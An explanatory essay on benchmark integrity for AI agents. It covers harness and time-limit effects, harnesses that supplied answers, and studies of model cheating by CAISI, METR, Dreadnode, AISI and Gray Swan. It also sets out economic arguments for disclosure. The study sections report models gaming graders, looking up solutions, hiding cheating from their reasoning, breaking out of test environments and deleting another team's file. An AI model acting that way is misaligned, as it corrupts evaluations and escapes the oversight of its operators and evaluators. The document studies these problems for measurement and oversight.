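More than half of the failed attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.1 ran out of time. The share ranged from 18% in Google's Gemini CLI harness to 68% in Claude Code, although the two harnesses ran different models. If one harness needs 50 minutes to complete a task and another needs 70, a one-hour limit fails the slower one even though it would have completed the task with more time.

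Buchanan and colleagues tested this by running OpenAI's models in both Codex, OpenAI's own harness, and Terminus-2, a simple harness that serves as Terminal-Bench's common baseline. A shorter conference version of the study, by Buchanan, Linderman and Re, in *Benchmarks as Software*, reports that switching the same model from Codex to Terminus-2 cut accuracy by up to 29.9 points. That is about twice the largest harness effect Epoch AI reported on SWE-bench Verified.

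The team then gave the agents up to 32 times as long. The gap of about 20 points for GPT-5.4 closed, and the gap of about 30 points for GPT-5.4 mini shrank to 5. The lower scores with Terminus-2 therefore came mostly from its being slower. A customer who plans to use Codex and needs quick results can still reasonably rely on the higher score. Comparing one model in Codex with another in Terminus-2 would be misleading, because the harness can affect the score as much as the model does.

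The smaller models solved more tasks as the time limit increased, but their scores levelled off below those of the stronger models. At the longest limit, few attempts ran out of time except those by the small Qwen 3.5 models. Most of the remaining failures are therefore better evidence of the agent's own limitations.

Memory and other computing resources also affect scores. The Chinese developer Z.ai had earlier repaired the environments of all 89 tasks to run properly with Claude Code. By its account, this alone raised the score of Claude Opus 4.5 from 52.4% to 57.9%. Where a resource limit had caused failures, Buchanan and colleagues raised it, usually to at least 1.5 times what the reference solution needed. This prevents correct solutions from failing for lack of resources, but it doesn't identify one correct time limit. Any fixed limit favours fast agents to some degree, so they recommend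 checking how much the results change when the limit does.

Such choices are legitimate if every competitor faces the same limits. On an earlier version of the benchmark, the company OpenBlock lengthened the time limits for its own agent, OB-1. It told the maintainers it had not known this was against the rules, and soon resubmitted.

### Harnesses that supply the answers

A more serious case followed on Terminal-Bench 2.0 in 2026, when the maintainers announced that several submitted harnesses had given agents answers or grading material. They said that OB-1's software contained encrypted solutions and that QuantFlow's agent, Pilot, came with the grading tests for each task. ForgeCode's agent begins each task by writing a file of instructions for itself, and in several cases it had put a solution from the internet in that file.

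The maintainers removed OB-1 and Pilot from the leaderboard and set the scores of ForgeCode's affected runs to zero. OpenBlock apologised publicly. QuantFlow said it had included the tests by accident, and the maintainers invited it to submit again.

The OB-1 and Pilot harnesses had the material before the model did any work, so almost any model run in them could have benefited. Their scores are poor evidence of what the model could do. Rerunning the same harness would not have exposed the problem, so an outsider would have had to inspect the software or read a record of the run.

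A model can also find a shortcut by itself in a harness that contains no answers. Then the submitter may have followed every rule, and the evidence is in what the model did during the run. ForgeCode's case falls between the two, because the agent found the solutions online but its harness then built them into the instructions for the rest of the task.

Terminal-Bench uses "cheating" only when submitters alter the test or supply answers, and calls a model's own shortcuts "reward hacking". Many other evaluators call those shortcuts cheating, so a headline about cheating on a benchmark may refer to something done by either the company or the model.

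Harbor, the software framework that hosts Terminal-Bench, offers 1,000 labelled run records for testing whether a judge model can tell these cases apart. A research team called DebugML contributed most of them. The labels mark 469 runs as cheating by the harness, 373 as a model's own shortcut, 154 as clean and four as refusals. The collection is meant for testing judges, so this mix doesn't show how common either problem is on the leaderboard.

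The maintainers also now require submitters to provide a full record of every passing run, which an AI judge checks. A run that exploited a loophole scores zero, and the maintainers immediately remove any submission that altered the test. Submitters can challenge the judge's findings. Full records also let people recheck old results when they discover a new loophole. NIST notes that SWE-bench users could recheck past submissions after learning that agents were finding fixes in a project's history, because the benchmark's public archive held the logs.

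### What counts as model cheating

In November 2025, Hamin and Edelman of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, published a widely applicable definition of cheating. Under this definition, a model cheats when it exploits a gap between what a task should measure and how the evaluator built it, and solves the task "in a way that subverts the validity of the measurement". Like the definition of benchmark gaming, it leaves out intent.

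CAISI distinguishes two types of cheating. In solution contamination, the model finds information that improperly reveals the answer, for example by looking up a published solution. This happens during the test, unlike contamination of the training data. In grader gaming, the model satisfies the automated grader without doing the intended work, for example by disabling a check that its code would fail.

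CAISI used a language model to search its records of earlier evaluations for cheating, and people confirmed each successful case. The table shows the share of runs in which cheating produced a successful solution.

| Benchmark | Task | Type of cheating | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Find a secret string, or flag, in a hacking puzzle | Solution contamination | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repair real software | Solution contamination | 0.1% |
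| SWE-bench Verified | Repair real software | Grader gaming | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, CAISI's version | Exploit a known software vulnerability | Grader gaming | 4.8% |

These rates are lower bounds, because the search may have missed cases. They are also averages, which can hide differences between models. CAISI found grader gaming on SWE-bench Verified in only one of the five models it checked, OpenAI's o4-mini, which passed five of 498 tasks this way. That raised its score by one percentage point.

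The cheating rate also depends on the tasks. On CVE-Bench, several models exploited the same few loopholes, producing the required effect on a server without using the intended vulnerability. Repairing those tasks would lower the rate even if the models stayed the same. NIST describes a larger effect: agents' performance fell by about 15% when Scale AI blocked their access to Hugging Face, a website that hosted many of the benchmarks they were taking.

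Failed attempts were much more common than successful ones. For instance, every model CAISI checked tried to guess the flag on at least one Cybench task, and none guessed correctly. Failed attempts do not inflate a score, but they affect any study that counts attempted cheating.

### METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

Evaluators who detect cheating still have to decide how to count it. In June 2026, cheating prevented METR, a nonprofit group that tests advanced models, from settling on a score. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) had already given examples of models exploiting faults in scoring code even though they disavowed such strategies when asked.

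METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its suite of software tasks under a confidentiality agreement with OpenAI. The test produces a 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task would take a person. A horizon of two hours means that the model has an even chance of completing tasks that take a person two hours. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) stresses that the horizon does not measure how long the model can run.

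METR counts a model as cheating if it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. It detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested in the same type of harness. It then calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

| How METR treated cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
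| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded from the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Not stated |

METR wrote that it did "not consider any of these numbers to represent a robust measurement" of the model's capabilities. Even the standard method gives an eightfold range, and the interval for discarded attempts extends beyond five years of full-time human work, so that estimate rules out very little.

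A simpler example shows how each rule works. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts, of which 50 succeed honestly, 20 pass by cheating and 30 fail. If cheating counts as failure, the score is 50%. If the evaluator discards the cheating attempts, it is 50 out of 80, or 62.5%. If cheating counts as success, it is 70%. More generally, if a share h of attempts succeed honestly and a share c pass by cheating, the three scores are

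h ≤ h/(1 − c) ≤ h + c

Discarding always gives a result between the other two, or equal to one of them.

The time horizon magnifies these differences because success rates tend to fall gradually as tasks get longer. If a model's success rate drops by 5 points each time the task length doubles, a change in the counting rule that adds 20 points at every length would double the length at which the model succeeds half the time four times over. A horizon of 11.3 hours would become about 180 hours. METR's suite also has few very long tasks to support such an estimate. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* describes a suite of more than 100 tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, so METR considers a figure of 270 hours far outside the range it can measure reliably.

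Each rule also depends on an assumption about what the model would have done without the shortcut. Counting cheating as failure understates the model's ability if it could have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting cheating as success assumes that it could have solved all of them, or that users don't care how it gets a passing grade. Discarding the attempts assumes the model would have done about as well on those tasks as on the others, which is doubtful if it cheats mainly when a task is hard. In METR's case, discarding the attempts also removed all the data for several especially informative long tasks.

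METR still drew two conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol's ability from evidence other than the time horizon. It judged that the model was not far beyond the best existing models, based on other benchmark results that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI. It also concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research.

### Why the counting rule belongs with the score

The rule for counting cheating can change which model appears better. With cheating counted as failure, GPT-5.6 Sol was roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer. If METR had counted cheating as success for GPT-5.6 Sol but kept its standard rule for the others, it would have appeared far ahead of both. A reader who sees only "11 hours" or "270 hours" cannot tell that both figures come from the same runs.

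An unpublished rule also makes selective reporting possible. Without inventing a result or running another test, a developer promoting a model could count disputed attempts as successes, and a developer trying to show that its model is not dangerous could count them as failures. An evaluator can prevent this by choosing the rule before seeing the results and publishing it with the number of attempts it affected. When that number is large, publishing the score under each rule, as METR did, also shows readers how much the choice affects the score.

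### Why measured rates range from 0.3% to 37%

In July 2026, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues at the AI security company Dreadnode reported far more cheating on Cybench than CAISI had found (0.3%). For *Every Model Cheats* (2026), they ran 22 models on 23 of the benchmark's medium-difficulty tasks. Without being told not to cheat, the models passed 210 times, and 78 of those passes (37.1%) showed signs of cheating.

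The two percentages have different denominators. CAISI divided successful cheating by all runs, but Kouremetis and colleagues divided it by passes. Without the instruction, 78 of their 506 runs were cheated passes, or 15.4%. This is still about 50 times CAISI's rate, and several other differences between the studies help to explain the remaining gap.

- CAISI counted a run only if cheating produced the solution. Kouremetis and colleagues counted any pass that showed signs of cheating, including a search for a published solution that may not have helped.
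- Dreadnode's agents had dedicated tools for searching and reading the web. The agents that CAISI caught had used general programming tools to get online.
- Most of the models that Dreadnode tested were newer. CAISI found successful cheating on Cybench only by o3 and GPT-5.
- CAISI reused old records from evaluations that it had run for other purposes, whereas Dreadnode designed its study to detect cheating and deliberately left out any warning in the first set of runs.

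Kouremetis and colleagues repeated the test with a short instruction not to cheat, and again with a detailed warning that cheating would mean automatic failure. One model's runs with the short instruction were invalid, so the table's row for that instruction covers 21 models.

| Instruction | Runs with attempted cheating | Share of passes with signs of cheating | Tasks passed | Tasks passed without signs of cheating |
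|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.0% | 37.1% | 41.5% | 26.1% |
| Short | 18.6% | 14.7% | 42.2% | 36.0% |
| Detailed warning | 8.5% | 5.9% | 36.6% | 34.4% |

A few sentences in the prompt therefore cut attempted cheating by about three-quarters, but eight models still had at least one cheated pass after the detailed warning. Web searches for solutions became much rarer, while attempts to find the answer inside the test environment rose slightly, from 15 runs to 20.

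Kouremetis and colleagues recommend publishing the last column, which they call the solve rate, alongside the ordinary pass rate. They attribute the whole 15-point gap between the two rates in the first row to cheating. But in the second row, with the short instruction, the models passed 36.0% of tasks without any sign of cheating, which suggests that they could have honestly solved many of the tasks they cheated on. By that measure, the pass rate in the first row overstated their ability by about 6 points, and the solve rate understated it by about 10.

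Claude Opus 4.8 is the clearest example. Without an instruction, it passed 19 of the 23 tasks but only eight of them cleanly, so its score was more than twice what it should have been. With the short instruction, it passed 20, all cleanly. After the detailed warning, it passed 14, also cleanly. The researchers ran each combination only once and estimate that chance alone can change a model's result by about four tasks, so the exact numbers are uncertain. Still, a model that cheats to pass a task doesn't necessarily lack the ability to pass it honestly.

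Rates differ just as widely when one group runs all the tests. Kouremetis and colleagues cite METR's 2025 finding that models cheated in 0.7% of runs on its general task suite but in over 30% on a suite of research engineering tasks. They also cite an analysis of SWE-bench Pro that flagged 18 to 25% of passes by Claude Opus models because the agents had exploited the project's history. A cheating rate therefore applies only to the model, tasks, tools and instructions that were tested.

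### Results from the second half of 2026

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a report on cheating in its own cybersecurity tests. It defines cheating as any action that breaks a task's rules or goes outside its scope to reach the goal by a shortcut. Every model AISI checked attempted this at least sometimes. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) gives the rates for five models, with 475 runs each.

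| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

If the runs were independent, each rate has a margin of error of about 2 to 3 percentage points. The difference between GPT-5.4 and Claude Mythos Preview is then too large to be due to chance, but the order of the three OpenAI models could easily be due to chance. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had METR's highest rate of detected cheating, was unexceptional here. METR notes that the prompts in the harness and the wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats.

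AISI used a language model to find these attempts and treats the rates as lower bounds. It also says that people review the runs behind its published capability scores, and that to its knowledge no undetected cheating has raised those scores. Asking the models would not have been an adequate substitute, because they did not consistently admit to cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. They also often left it out of their written reasoning.

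Some attempts to cheat went beyond the test itself. A configuration error had made one of AISI's tasks impossible, and the model working on it tried to get into the institute's evaluation systems from outside, which set off a security alert. AISI reported no damage. In the same month, a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a controlled test environment and broke into Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation, according to the Ukrainian news report *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA, 2026).

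Researchers disagree about whether more capable models cheat more often. AISI and Kouremetis et al. found no clear relationship. NIST cites an experiment by Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic researchers in which more capable models generally did cheat more often. The coding tasks in that experiment were impossible to pass without breaking the rules, so the result may mainly show what models do when they can't succeed legitimately. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) concludes that more capable models cheat in more sophisticated ways. AISI thinks training methods strongly influence how often models cheat, which would explain why capability alone doesn't predict it.

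In the newest results, cheating rates vary widely between models. On 1 December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, including one for reward hacking. The tracker reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios, for 20 models. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%. InternetUA gives 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and 50.9% for Grok 4.7. Among Google's models, the rate was 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

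These figures do not show how much cheating has inflated the models' benchmark scores. Gray Swan's scenarios imitate ordinary work, and its definition includes overstepping a boundary to finish a job. Faisal describes an agent that had to free up storage space and deleted a large file another team was still using. Such an agent may be dangerous to use, but its score on a mathematics or coding test is not necessarily misleading.

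A low cheating rate could also mean that developers trained their newest models to cheat less, or that the models cheat in ways monitors miss. METR raised the second possibility in its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, whose misbehaviour was fairly easy to see. It wrote that a future model with far fewer visible faults could worry it more, because training might have taught that model to avoid detection. METR added that evaluators can't settle the matter with an ordinary pre-release test, because they would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

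## The argument that disclosure protects trust

METR's three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol showed readers how much one counting rule could change a result. Most published scores come with far less information about how the evaluator produced them. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada argues that without transparent reporting, "results cannot be trusted, compared, or used to make real decisions". The argument behind that claim has five premises:

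1. Readers cannot check most scores for themselves.
2. Choices that developers and evaluators don't report can move a score by more than the gap between rival models.
3. Disclosing those choices lets other people detect gaming, discount an inflated score or repeat the test.
4. The prospect of detection deters developers from gaming.
5. Without disclosure, readers have to discount honest scores along with gamed ones.

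The first two premises have good support. The other three hold only under conditions that benchmarks meet in some cases but not others.

### What readers cannot check

Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, describe trying to choose between two published SWE-bench Verified scores that were about ten points apart for nominally the same model. After an afternoon with both reports and the benchmark's code, they still didn't know which score to cite. One score came from the official harness and the other from a custom one, and neither report gave enough detail to show whether the scores were comparable.

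Rerunning a test is often impractical. The original SWE-bench has 2,294 tasks, and WebArena, which tests how well agents use websites, has 812. Running an agent on all the tasks in benchmarks like these costs thousands of dollars per model. Companies also sometimes replace a model without announcing it or changing its name, so someone who repeats a test six months later may be testing a different model.

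Outside evaluators check some results by rerunning the tests, but they can't tell from a rerun whether there was contamination or how many other versions the developer tried. Customers with the staff and money to run their own tests have the least need for published scores.

Unreported choices can easily shift a score by more than the difference between two models. On Terminal-Bench, changing the harness alone could lower a model's score by far more points than usually separate adjacent models on a leaderboard. But rankings sometimes hold despite large changes in scores, as they did when Buchanan and colleagues repaired that benchmark's faulty tasks.

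Unlike those repairs, which applied to every agent, a developer's choices apply only to its own model. Suppose two models score 80 and 76 in a plain harness, and a tailored harness would add 8 points to either. If both developers use the tailored harness, the better model still leads, 88 to 84. If only the weaker model's developer uses it, the weaker model leads, 84 to 80. A reader who doesn't know which harness each developer used can't tell whether a lead comes from the model or the harness.

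### How well people correct for a disclosed problem

Different disclosures allow different checks. An outsider needs the full set-up to repeat a test. Readers can discount a score for lucky selection only if they know how many versions the developer tested. Someone has to read the records of the runs to detect cheating. Published material made audits of this kind possible on Arena, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench.

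Even after disclosure, ordinary readers may not correct a score by the right amount. The best evidence comes from experiments on conflicts of interest, in which an adviser gains by misleading the person who relies on the advice. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore found that disclosing such a conflict can leave that person worse off (*The Dirt on Coming Clean*, 2005). Cain's dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, gives the details of the experiment.

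The researchers asked 147 students to play one of two roles. Estimators guessed the value of six jars of coins, which they saw from about three feet away for ten seconds. Advisers examined the jars closely, knew that each held between $10 and $30, and sent the estimators a suggested value. Estimators always earned more for accurate guesses. In one group, advisers also earned more when the estimators were accurate. In the other two groups, advisers earned more when the estimators guessed too high, but the researchers told the estimators this in only one of those groups.

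The jars held $18.16 on average. The table shows what happened in each group.

| | Advisers paid for accuracy | Advisers paid for high guesses, not disclosed | Advisers paid for high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Average guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Average size of the error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

Disclosure led advisers to exaggerate more. On average, estimators set their guesses about $2.50 further from the advice, but the advice had risen by $4.00. Their guesses also became more scattered, with some much too high and others much too low, so the average error grew even though the average guess, $18.14, was almost exactly right.

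Cain and colleagues give two explanations for the extra exaggeration. Advisers may inflate their advice because they expect estimators to discount it, or they may feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned. A later paper by the same researchers, *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), reports two studies of these mechanisms.

Cain acknowledges a weakness in the coin experiment. Students tended to underestimate the jars' value, so inflated advice was sometimes closer to the truth than honest advice. A second experiment, with 261 people, replaced the jars with four houses in Pittsburgh and gave everyone much more information. Each adviser worked with the same estimator throughout and wrote out the disclosure by hand. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers suggested an average of $236,137 when their conflict was hidden and $255,394 when it was disclosed.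 Estimators discounted the advice significantly this time, which tended to make their guesses more accurate. But advisers had again exaggerated more under disclosure, so estimators had more to correct.

A warning may fail even when the source of the information doesn't react to it. Cain and Moore asked 112 students factual questions, such as the population of the United States, after suggesting an answer that was 50% too high or too low. Some students also read that the suggestion came from someone who wanted them to answer too high or too low. The suggested figures strongly influenced the answers, and the warnings had no significant effect. A launch-day score may also keep influencing readers after they learn that it is unreliable.

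These experiments tested the disclosure of an interest, which reveals the likely direction of a bias but not its size. A reader who learns that a developer paid for a benchmark is in much the same position as the estimators. Disclosing a method can be more useful. For example, if a developer reports how many versions it tested, a reader can estimate how much luck added to the best score.

Some disclosures of method are too vague for readers to correct a score. Meta described its Arena model as experimental, for instance, but readers could not estimate from that how much lower the released version would rank. To correct a score, readers need a disclosure that shows how many points to subtract, or someone with the necessary skill to work out the number and publish it.

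### When the prospect of detection deters gaming

A developer that cares only about money will game a benchmark if

gain from gaming > chance of detection × loss if detected

In the earlier game between two developers, gaming the benchmark earned a developer an extra $20 million. Suppose detection would cost that developer $100 million in lost sales. If the chance of detection is 5%, the expected loss is $5 million, so gaming is profitable. It stops being profitable when the chance rises above 20%.

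Disclosure can raise the chance of detection by letting many people examine the published records. If ten outsiders do so, and each independently has a 5% chance of noticing the problem, the chance that at least one notices is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The expected loss is then $40 million, twice the gain. In practice the outsiders may all look in the same places, which would make the chance of detection lower than 40%.

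The size of the loss matters just as much. If detection costs the developer only $40 million, a 40% chance of detection produces an expected loss of $16 million, which is less than the $20 million gain, so gaming still pays. The formula also applies only if the developer keeps its gain after detection, which is realistic when the truth comes out long after launch and customers have already signed contracts. If quick detection would cancel the gain as well, the developer would compare (1 − d) × $20 million with d × $100 million, where d is the chance of detection. A chance of about 17% would then deter it.

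Some experiments support the idea that people give more honest advice when they risk exposure. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, review three sets of them. Koch and Schmidt found that disclosure reduced bias when advisers could build a reputation and advisees received feedback. Church and Kuang found the same when advisees could punish bad advice, as did Sah in medical settings with a strong norm of putting patients first.

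Cain and Banker object that these experiments made lies too easy to recognise. Koch and Schmidt told advisers a narrow range that contained the true value, and many gave advice outside it. Feedback after each round then exposed them. In Church and Kuang's experiment, an adviser who gave bad advice was certain to pay a penalty once the investor asked for one. Church and Kuang acknowledge that bad advice is harder to identify outside the laboratory, where it may be due to bad luck. Cain has an interest in this dispute because these studies challenged experiments he had run earlier, but the designs, as described, support the objection.

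Disclosure therefore deters some kinds of benchmark gaming much better than others. A harness that contains encrypted answers is hard to explain away once someone inspects it. But a developer that trains on thousands of tasks resembling the test can plausibly say it was teaching the model to program. Publishing the training recipe would reveal the practice but not settle whether it was gaming, so the developer would have less to fear from disclosure.

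Developers might also switch from methods they would have to disclose to methods they wouldn't. Cain's dissertation argues that people will avoid the technical conditions that trigger a disclosure rule, even if doing so leaves them somewhat worse off. For example, a rule that covered only the number of versions tested would make training for the test relatively more attractive.

Competition may provide some deterrence without any rule. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy report another coin-jar experiment, in which advisers had reputations to protect. They conclude that mandatory disclosure can make the problem worse and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. This works only if clients can learn which advisers are reliable, which is difficult when a company can't easily check a model's score.

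Deterrence has no effect on gaming that a team doesn't notice it is doing. Cain and Banker argue that most bias in medicine is unintentional, because doctors with a financial interest come to believe that the profitable treatment is the best one. An engineering team that keeps every small change that raises a score may likewise believe that it has improved the model. To prevent this kind of error, the team has to limit its own choices before it sees the results.

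### What happened when medical researchers declared their outcomes in advance

Medical researchers have tried this kind of disclosure rule. Before a clinical trial begins, they register its design and primary outcome, the result by which they will judge the treatment. Without this rule, they could measure many outcomes and report the most favourable. Suppose a useless treatment has a 2.5% chance of appearing beneficial on any one outcome. With ten independent outcomes, the chance that it appears beneficial on at least one is 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or about 22%.

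Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, looked for a change in trial results after registration became standard. They studied 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute and each with direct costs of more than $500,000 a year. They recalculated every trial's results by the same method and compared trials published before 2000 with those published from 2000 onwards.

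| | Before 2000 | From 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 30 | 25 |
| Registered before publication | 0 | 25 |
| Significant benefit on the primary outcome | 17 (57%) | 2 (8%) |
| No significant effect | 12 | 22 |
| Significant harm | 1 | 1 |

A difference this large would be very unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.0005). But every later trial was registered and no earlier one was, so the decline could be due to registration or to anything else that changed around 2000, as Kaplan and Irvin say.

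They considered several other explanations. The later trials did not use tougher comparisons, since 64% of them compared the treatment with a placebo, against 60% of the earlier ones. Companies contributed money or medicines to 23 of the 25 later trials, which would be expected to make favourable results more likely. But ordinary care for heart patients had improved, which made it harder for a new treatment to show a benefit. The institute had also become more directly involved in running trials.

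The best evidence for registration comes from the later trials' other outcomes. In 12 of the 25, researchers found a significant benefit on some heart-related outcome that they had not named as primary. If researchers had been free to choose the primary outcome after seeing the results, 12 to 14 of the trials (48 to 56%) could have reported a success, depending on whether the two with a primary benefit were among the 12. That is close to the 57% before 2000. Selective reporting could therefore account for nearly all of the change, but this calculation doesn't prove that the earlier researchers chose their outcomes this way.

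A developer that picks the best five of 20 benchmarks is making the same kind of choice. Naming the benchmarks, the number of attempts and the scoring rule in advance would prevent this and, unlike deterrence, wouldn't require anyone to prove bad intent. Major medical journals also made trial registration a condition of publication, so researchers who refused couldn't publish in them.

However, a requirement to declare tests in advance is easier to evade with a public benchmark than with a medical trial. A heart trial needs patients and takes years, so researchers can't secretly run it first to see the result. A developer can run a public benchmark privately, look at the score and then announce that it plans to use that benchmark. The declaration is much stronger evidence if the developer couldn't have seen the test items before making it.

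### How gamed scores reduce the value of honest ones

Suppose that several developers report a score of 80. Half of their models have a true score of 80, and the other half have a true score of 70 that gaming has raised by 10 points. A reader who can't tell them apart should value each model at

0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 70 = 75

If a share g of reported scores are inflated by b points and readers cannot tell which, they should subtract g × b from every score. For example, if half the scores are inflated by ten points, readers should subtract five points from each. An honest developer then gets credit for five points less than its model deserves, and a developer that games the benchmark gets credit for five points more.

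In *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), the economist George Akerlof showed how far this problem can go. He describes a used-car market in which only the sellers know a car's quality. Quality, x, is spread evenly between 0 and 2. A car is worth x to its owner and 1.5x to a buyer, so every car could be sold at a price that suits both sides.

At any price p up to 2, owners offer only cars worth less than p to them. The average quality on sale is p/2, so a buyer values an average car at 1.5 × p/2, or 0.75p. That is less than the price, so nobody buys. Lowering the price doesn't help, because the owners of the better remaining cars then withdraw too. The market disappears, although buyers and sellers could have profitably traded every car if both had known its quality. Akerlof concludes that the cost of dishonesty includes the honest business it drives away, as well as the money that cheated buyers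 lose.

Benchmarks are unlikely to collapse in this way. An honest developer loses nothing by publishing a score, so it has no reason to stop just because readers discount the score. Customers can also learn about a model from trials and other benchmarks. The greater danger is that honest developers will start gaming benchmarks too.

As more developers game benchmarks, readers have reason to discount reported scores more. If 80% of developers inflate their scores by 10 points, a reported 80 corresponds to a true score of 72 on average. If all of them do, it corresponds to 70. Readers who know this will subtract 10 points from every score and no longer overrate any model. But if a developer whose model truly scores 80 stops gaming, it will report 80 and readers will value the model at 70. Every developer then has to game to get the credit its model deserves.

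All of this assumes that readers discount scores correctly, and the experiments on conflicts of interest suggest that many won't. If readers take every score of 80 at face value, honest developers keep the credit they deserve, but customers who choose a gamed model get one 10 points worse than they expected. The fifth premise is therefore too simple, because a lack of disclosure hurts honest developers when readers are sceptical, but hurts the readers themselves when they are trusting.

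### Why silence should count as bad news

In the lemons model, honest developers have a reason to disclose. A developer that can prove its 80 is genuine recovers the five points it had lost, and the scores that remain unproven then look more suspicious. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in 1981 that, under certain conditions, this process continues until almost everyone discloses. Grossman's paper is *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*. Milgrom's, *Good News and Bad News*, presents the idea as a game between a buyer and a salesman who can conceal facts but can't misreport them.

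Suppose five developers know that their models' true scores are 90, 80, 70, 60 and 50. Each can publish proof of its score or stay silent. Readers assume that a silent developer's model has the average score of all the models whose developers are still silent.

| Models whose developers are silent | Value readers give them | Who then gains by disclosing |
|---|---|---|
| 90, 80, 70, 60, 50 | 70 | 90 and 80 |
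| 70, 60, 50 | 60 | 70 |
| 60, 50 | 55 | 60 |
| 50 | 50 | Nobody |

Readers can infer even the last undisclosed score, because only the developer of the worst model has no reason to disclose it. Milgrom calls the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism". The buyer assumes that a salesman withholds information only if it is very unfavourable, so the salesman's best response is to disclose everything. If this worked for benchmarks, no one would have to require disclosure.

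Milgrom's result depends on several conditions that often fail for AI scores. One is that disclosure has no drawbacks for the developer. Developers may have to reveal methods that rivals can copy, and publishing test items can make later gaming easier. Suppose these drawbacks are equivalent to losing 12 points. The first two developers still gain by disclosing, since they end up with 78 and 68, and readers give the remaining three 60. The developer with a true 70 would end up with 58, so it stays silent, along with the two below it. Readers then underrate some of the undisclosed models and overrate others.

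Claims must also be verifiable. If nobody can check a developer's statement that it tested only one version, a developer that tested 27 can say the same, so readers learn nothing from the statement. OpenAI's verbal promise not to train on FrontierMath had this problem, because an honest developer and a dishonest one could both have made it.

The argument works only if readers know that a silent developer has a result to disclose. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* considers a seller whose product tests are sometimes inconclusive. A seller with bad results can then stay silent and be mistaken for one whose tests were inconclusive. Suppose five more developers have models with the same range of quality as the five above but have never run the benchmark. Readers can't tell them from developers who are hiding a score. The developers with true scores of 60 and 50 now stay silent, and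 readers value all seven silent models at (5 × 70 + 60 + 50)/7, or about 66, which overrates the model that scored 50 by about 16 points.

This is a realistic problem for AI scores. Readers usually can't tell whether a developer ran a benchmark that is missing from its published results, or privately tested other versions of its model, so they have no particular reason to treat the developer's silence as bad news.

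Finally, readers have to draw the right conclusion when information is withheld. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in a laboratory game. A sender with private information decided whether to reveal it to a receiver, who then had to act with or without it. The researchers also asked both players what they believed about each other.

Senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to react, and on average their expectations were accurate. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence unless they received repeated feedback, so the senders who withheld bad news were right to think they could benefit from doing so.

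If readers in the five-developer example kept assuming that a silent developer had scored 70, the developers with true scores of 60 and 50 would never disclose. Readers might eventually become more suspicious through feedback, but they get little of it on AI scores. A customer who buys a disappointing model may never find out that the developer withheld a bad result, or may blame their own software. A common list of facts to report would help, because readers could see which ones a developer had left out.

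### Trust and trustworthiness

A disclosure that readers understand can still lower their trust in a score, and sometimes it should. In O'Neill and Bardrick's *Trust, Trustworthiness And Transparency* (2017), a briefing on trust in business, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argues that it would be foolish simply to aim for more trust, and that the better aim is to trust people and institutions that deserve it and mistrust those that don't. O'Neill's example is the financier Bernie Madoff, whose clients needed to trust him less. He defrauded hundreds of people of billions of dollars over almost two decades.

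O'Neill holds that judging whether someone is trustworthy means judging their honesty, their competence and their reliability in both. A benchmark result can be untrustworthy because of a failure in only one of these. OpenAI apparently believed SWE-bench Verified was sound when it published the benchmark, so the faults its later audit found were evidence about competence, not honesty. Disclosing who funded a benchmark helps readers judge the risk of dishonesty, but not whether the grader rejects correct answers.

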